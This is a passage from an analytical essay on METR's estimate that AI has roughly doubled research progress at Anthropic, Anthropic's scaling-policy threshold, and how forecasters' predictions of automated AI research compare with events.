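Readers can't check how METR weighed the evidence. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the things METR saw but could not describe. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers it significant that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But the bottleneck analysis was redacted, so readers have to take METR's word for this finding. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check but argued that the details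 were commercially sensitive.

Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR disclosed that one team member had discussed a role with Anthropic and received a job offer. That person declined it, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed the work. METR is the only outside source for the 80%, and it needs Anthropic's goodwill for future access. None of this suggests that the estimate is too high or too low.

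### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

If AI has doubled overall progress, labour uplift must be much more than twofold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates in three steps that it would have to be about tenfold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

1. **From overall progress to algorithms.** Progress here means growth in effective compute. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to supply all the extra progress. Cotra estimates that they would need to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, then uses a range of 2 to 3 because both the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
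2. **From algorithms to labour.** Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas model in which labour and experiment compute matter equally, so the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. Algorithms that improve 2 to 3 times as fast then require 4 to 9 times the labour.
3. **Harder ideas.** Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. To stay at the higher pace, the uplift has to keep growing. After several months of this, Cotra guesses, it has to be about tenfold.

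The range in the first step depends on how much of all progress algorithms used to supply. If they supplied half, they must now supply 1.5 units instead of 0.5, which is 3 times as much. If they supplied two thirds, the factor is 2.5.

The other two steps are much less certain. In the table, algorithms have to improve 2.5 times as fast, their efficiency normally triples each year, and each doubling of efficiency doubles the research input needed for the same growth rate. The columns show how the required labour uplift depends on how long AI has kept progress at the doubled pace.

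| Weight of labour in research | At the start | After three months | After six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 (Redwood Research's exponent) | 5 times | 11 times | 24 times |
| 0.5 (Cotra) | 6 times | 14 times | 32 times |
| 0.33 (from OpenAI's 2024 budget) | 16 times | 54 times | 185 times |

Tenfold is therefore reasonable if labour matters about as much as compute and AI became the main cause only a few months ago. It is too low if AI has been the main cause since early 2026. The table's range also includes the fortyfold uplift that Anthropic thought in April would be needed to double progress.

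In informal emoji polls on Slack in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, which is close to Cotra's tenfold uplift. Cotra thinks this matches the calculation surprisingly well, but METR treats the polls as very loose evidence. The two figures also measure different things. Cotra's means that researchers get ten days of thinking, reading, talking and coding for every day that passes outside, while the staff may have had only their coding in mind.

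Kwa had estimated an uplift of about 2.8 from coding agents in the second quarter of 2026. Under Cotra's square-root rule, algorithms would then improve about 1.7 times as fast, and overall progress would be 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. AI would account for less than half of a doubling in the pace of progress, which fits METR's view that other causes mattered more at first. But to reach ten, the uplift would have had to more than triple in a few months.

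But if extra labour alone really made algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast, scarce experiments can't be a strict bottleneck. In the earlier example with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, even unlimited labour could only double the pace of research. The bottleneck argument and METR's 80% figure are therefore each a reason to doubt the other.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when the company must take extra safety measures, has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to 金融界's *Anthropic警告：AI可能很快进入自我加速阶段，等人类察觉或为时已晚* (2026), a company reaches it when AI either can do the work of the entire research team at a similar cost or at least doubles the pace of progress.

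Cotra gives two conditions for the doubling. Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities to improve twice as fast as they did at their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the acceleration must be plausibly attributable to AI doing AI research rather than to compute or other inputs. This threshold is easier to meet than the one METR tried to measure, because an expected doubling counts and AI only has to be a plausible cause. Using Anthropic's fastest earlier period as the baseline, rather than an average one, makes the threshold harder to meet.

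| Date in 2026 | Document | Position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report | AI makes research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | Private version of that report | Central estimate just below 2; more than 2 is plausible |
| Late September | System card for Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times as fast |
| 2 November | First amendment to the share prospectus | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
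| 5 November | METR's assessment | About 2 times as fast |
| 9 November | System card for Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, though Anthropic is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment to the prospectus | Anthropic has met the threshold, based on expected progress |

The public August report was more definite than the private version. In the private version, Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also that the true figure might exceed two. METR calculated from the same private figures that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. Brinsa reports METR's view that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The criticism is fair because the estimate is too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and the public wording left out the possibility that the true figure was already above 2.

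METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the assessment, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. In its May review of the previous risk report, METR had objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration well before AI could do all of the research.

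Anthropic has since disclosed that it had in the past failed to notice a large acceleration in its research until after it had happened, according to its 2 November filing, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) quotes in Chinese translation. Some delay is hard to avoid when the evidence comes from finished models. If the slope of the index rises from 15 to 29 points a year, scores gain little more than one point a month on the old trend. Because each score is uncertain by about three points, the difference takes roughly three months to stand out. The models also lag behind the research that produced them.

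This is a good reason to act on expectations, as Anthropic did on 10 November when it announced that it had met the threshold because of "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) notes that this is compatible with the Mythos 5.2 system card from the day before, since the card covers one model and the announcement covers where the company thinks its research is going. Cotra had gone further four days before the announcement, concluding from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

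Anthropic's statement about accelerating AI appeared among the risks in its share prospectus, and an outside evaluator had just reached a similar conclusion from data that investors could not see. Both facts count against dismissing the statement as a sales pitch, as sceptics may. In the first amendment to the filing, Anthropic also wrote that it did not intend to let Claude design and develop frontier models entirely by itself without effective human oversight, even if that became technically possible. It was considering a policy change to ensure that people stay in control of the work.

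## Forecasts of AI research automation compared with what happened

Several well-known forecasters had expected much less acceleration than METR estimated at Anthropic. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, calculates from METR's figures that AI progress was sped up about 1.7 times in November 2026. Three months earlier, the group had run its model with the assumptions of Daniel Kokotajlo, its most bullish author, and even that version put the chance of such a large speed-up below 4% (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). Other forecasts, some by the same people, had predicted much faster progress than occurred.

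### Panels with resolved questions

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about risks to humanity. Some were experts in the subjects and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and finds the two groups about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, as models did much better than they expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* adds that the superforecasters underestimated progress more than the experts did.

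Enthusiasts' public predictions often erred the other way, overestimating progress. *2025 in AI predictions* lists several for that year. Elon Musk thought AI would probably be smarter than any single human. Victor Taelin was willing to bet up to $100,000 that the company he founded would have an algorithm as good as he is at proving theorems in a proof assistant. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous math problems. The review rates Musk's prediction mostly false and the other two false.

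Experts were far more cautious about the same mathematics problems. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveyed 277 experts in August and September 2025 for its *Wave 2* (2025). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. This happened 14 months after the survey closed, when the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, according to Understanding AI.

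This event came very early for a forecast of 60% by 2040, though it doesn't prove the forecast wrong. If the chance had been the same every year, the forecast would imply only about a 7% chance in the first 14 months. McLau's prediction counts as false, although it missed the date by less than eleven months. The model also came from a different company than predicted.

In a survey run by the website AI Digest, 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Most came from its newsletter and its followers on X, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the results:

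| Question | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench score (1 is the human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, a test of hacking skills | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, a test of simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
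| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The survey's starting figure for revenue was out of date, but that explains only part of the forecast error. Many respondents assumed revenue would grow two- to threefold, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion.

People who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the next year's benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected it later, so accuracy on those scores is little guide to whose long-range forecast to trust. Epoch AI suggests that people can agree about future scores and still disagree about how much the scores mean. It describes this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that human-level AI is decades away.

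### METR's pilot study

None of these questions were about whether AI would speed up AI research. In August 2025, METR (2025) published a pilot study on that subject with eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. They estimated the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would be three times the earlier pace. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

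METR then asked how possible test results would change these estimates. If AI outperformed people on month-long, open-ended research projects, the medians would be 20.5% and 18%, so the two groups would nearly agree. Superhuman scores on RE-Bench would change the estimates little, because many participants already expected such scores by 2027. Agents had nearly saturated RE-Bench by early 2026, as those participants expected.

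The main question is still open. A qualifying period has to begin by the start of 2027 to end before 2029. If progress runs at twice the old pace in 2027, it will have to run at four times the old pace in 2028. METR's estimate for Anthropic doesn't settle the question, because it covers only one company and compares its progress with a later period.

The groups disagreed far more about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, such as world energy use halving or doubling within a year. The experts' median estimates were above 18% and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%, and a gap remained when they assumed a tenfold acceleration. There were few participants, and their answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude, so the medians could easily have been different.

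### *AI 2027* and its revisions

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, describes a fictional company, OpenBrain. By the end of 2026, AI makes OpenBrain's software research 1.9 times as fast. During 2027 the company automates most of its research, reaches ten times the normal pace and builds a superhuman AI researcher. Superintelligence follows by the end of the year. A co-author explains in *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?* that this timeline was faster than the group's median forecasts, but close to the dates most of them considered most likely.

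They have revised their forecasts several times since.

| Date | Main reason | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | A new model with less speed-up before AI fully automates coding | Full automation of coding three to five years later than in the old model |
| February 2026 | Progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace | The climb from automated coding to superintelligence runs from mid-2028 to mid-2030 |
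| August 2026 | Progress now at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, with new data on coding | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | METR's assessment of Anthropic | A superhuman AI researcher probably arrives in 2027 |

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) made the change in December. Two months later, the project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the scenario with events. *AI 2027* had predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. It had also predicted $18 billion in revenue for OpenAI, slightly below the actual figure of about $20 billion. The 65% is an average across categories of predictions. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%, and taking their median gives 84%.

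*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the August revision, introduced a simple way to forecast the full automation of coding. The method extrapolates uplift minus 1, because an uplift of 1 means AI adds nothing. Kokotajlo put coding uplift at 2, assumed that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and guessed that full automation corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the method forecasts full automation in May 2028.

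Surveys of Anthropic's staff implied faster growth. Their estimate of coding uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 had doubled about every two months. The authors lengthened this doubling time to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-term trend. The same calculation then gives November 2027, so a modest disagreement about the doubling time moves the date by half a year.

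By November, Lifland and colleagues thought that AI's contribution was five months ahead of the scenario. From METR's report, they derive a 1.7-fold speedup in all progress, whereas the scenario's 1.9-fold speedup covers only software research. If software supplies half of all progress, a 1.7-fold overall speedup requires software to improve 2.4 times as fast, which is more than the scenario's 1.9.

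The revisions of December 2025 and November 2026 both depended on how much AI speeds up research before it can do all of it. The authors lengthened their forecasts when they lowered their estimate of this speedup, and shortened them when METR's estimate turned out much higher. Their latest forecast therefore depends heavily on an estimate whose main evidence is secret. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup at Anthropic were a factor of 1.3 or 3. If AI supplied 80% of the extra speed, progress without it would run at 1.06 or 1.4 times the old pace, so AI itself would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 or 2.1.

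### Greenblatt's forecast for 2026

According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. Greenblatt's range fits Redwood Research's guess from April of a 1.55-fold labour speed-up. By Redwood's formula, that makes overall progress about 1.18 times as fast.

METR's estimate of 2 includes acceleration from causes other than AI. If Greenblatt meant only AI's contribution, the comparable figure is 1.7. Even then, AI added two to five times as much speed as Greenblatt expected. The forecast was probably too low, at least for Anthropic, but given METR's uncertainty it could still have been right. An overall acceleration of 1.3 would put AI's contribution inside Greenblatt's range.

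Greenblatt was also sceptical of Anthropic's own forecast that powerful AI would arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives this about a 6% chance, using a definition written to make the forecast testable. Greenblatt credits Anthropic for making a prediction, but wishes the company had been more precise and had also predicted intermediate steps. The deadline has not yet passed.

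### What researchers told interviewers

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at frontier companies, four used to work at one, nine were at universities and five worked elsewhere. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

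The 80% figure may not hold for AI researchers in general, because people who already took recursive self-improvement seriously were probably more likely to be invited and to accept. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, whom they found partly by searching for papers on the subject and partly through personal contacts and recommendations, and only 14% took part.

Seventeen participants described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at coding and then gradually takes over research. They disagreed about when this would happen and whether there were obstacles. Those at frontier companies mostly thought steady improvement would be enough, while academics more often thought it would take a conceptual breakthrough. Participants raised compute as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Fifteen participants distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them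 out, and often expected that having the ideas would be harder for AI.

Each side had an explanation for the other's view. Laboratory staff said they had seen earlier objections proved wrong. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism and treats talk of an intelligence explosion as slightly crackpot. Sceptics noted that companies gain from exaggeration, and some laboratory staff acknowledged that believers tend to join laboratories. The divide is not complete, since the academics Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio co-wrote Chan and colleagues' paper with OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark.

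A few participants named milestones that can now be checked. One thought that a 40-hour time horizon might be five doublings away. At the seven-month doubling time METR had published that March, models would have reached that horizon in mid-2028, but METR's estimate for the best models reached about a working week in November 2026. Another participant suggested watching for AI that gives researchers a tenfold uplift. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about 12-fold a year later, though only in informal polls. People still directed the research at that point, so neither milestone marks full automation.

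### Laboratory targets as forecasts

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "plausible" that the company would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028 (quoted in Ammon News, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, 2026). On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the intern goal "according to our measurements". By "intern", OpenAI means a system that works on clearly specified research tasks while people direct it, and that can finish some tasks a skilled researcher would need a few days for.

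OpenAI set this target, defined it, took the measurements and judged the result. It didn't specify how often the system has to succeed or how much help it may have. An agent that finished one three-day task in ten, with a person correcting it along the way, would arguably qualify. In October, agents' unaided success rate was 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks, as Udinmwen reports, and 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. It was presumably lower still on tasks that take several days. If the target had been to finish half of the multi-day tasks unaided, OpenAI would probably have missed it.

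The definition still fairly describes an intern, since human interns also need direction and often fail. But a target this loose is very hard to miss, so meeting it is weak evidence that OpenAI's forecasts are accurate.

The goal for 2028 is no clearer so far. OpenAI describes a system that works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) says this system could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. Because no amount is given, "less" could describe almost any improvement on today's agents. A better test would be to give the system questions from unpublished papers and have the papers' authors judge its answers, as in the shadow evaluations. OpenAI could choose the questions, budget and pass mark now, and let outsiders grade the answers in 2028.

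### Projections of full automation

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to forecast when AI researchers would become superhuman, which they define roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

| Method | Projected date |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
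| Extend the growth in uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The rough agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them use data from the same company. The full model gives a later date if it also has to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026. Its developers have not settled on why it failed to predict METR's result.

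Benjamin Todd also extrapolated Anthropic's automation data. In his projection, which Mowshowitz quotes, Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and may be close to automating all of it by the end of that year. Such dates depend on the assumed shape of the curve. Claude led under 1% of the work in February 2026 and about 26% in August. A straight line from 1% through 26% reaches 50% in February 2027 and 100% a year later. An S-shaped curve through the same points passes 50% in October 2026 and 90% in February 2027.

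Both curves show work that Claude leads under supervision. Full automation means AL5, where a person is hardly involved, and Claude did none of the work at that level in August. There is no AL5 trend to extend, and the last tasks to reach that level may well be the hardest.

Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, because each doubling of the pace takes less time than the last, as in Yudkowsky's early argument about computing speed. Suppose progress now runs at twice the old pace, and every amount of progress that used to take a year doubles the pace again. The next doubling then takes six months, the one after it takes three, and the whole series ends within a year.

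The result changes a lot if each doubling of the pace needs more progress than the last. If each needs 1.5 times as much, the whole series of doublings takes two years. If each needs twice as much, every doubling takes six months and the series never ends. If each needs more than twice as much, every doubling takes longer than the one before. Nobody has measured this ratio at a laboratory.

Other people who follow the field closely have changed their forecasts less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had expected superintelligence to take most of a decade. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects it by 2030, partly because of AI's progress in fields where a computer can check the answers.

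*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarises a debate in which Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Both agreed that a 20% chance is already high enough for the world to need a plan.

### Results that would separate them

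These views predict different things for 2027. The table gives what each would lead one to expect.

| Result to watch | If gains compound | If recent trends simply continue | If bottlenecks dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of Anthropic's capability index, about 29 points a year in late 2026 | Rises towards 60 points a year or more | Stays near 29 | Falls back |
| Share of model development that AI does without supervision | Most of it by late 2027 | Grows quickly, perhaps to most of it around the end of 2027 | Stays small, and people still choose and judge the experiments |
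| Open-ended research projects that take people a month | Agents match good researchers within months | Agents match them around the end of 2027 | Agents still fail at most of them |

The index can distinguish Cotra's scenario from the others fairly soon. It is less useful for distinguishing Todd's projection from a sceptic's, because research could become fully automated in 2027 without any further acceleration beforehand. The share of unsupervised work is more useful for that comparison, but only if Anthropic keeps publishing it and rating tasks the same way.

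Outsiders can run the month-long projects. In METR's pilot study, the result of these projects also brought experts and superforecasters closest to agreement on the chance of a threefold acceleration. To test the compute bottleneck, a laboratory would have to keep the number of chips it uses for experiments fixed while its agents improved. If discoveries kept coming faster, compute for experiments would not be the main limit.

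Erdil and Kokotajlo also made predictions for 2027, but Erdil's do not help much in judging whose forecast is better. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and can control robots to do simple chores, such as folding laundry, at about human speed. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, which could presumably do both. If AI can do neither by the end of 2027, both forecasts will have been too fast.
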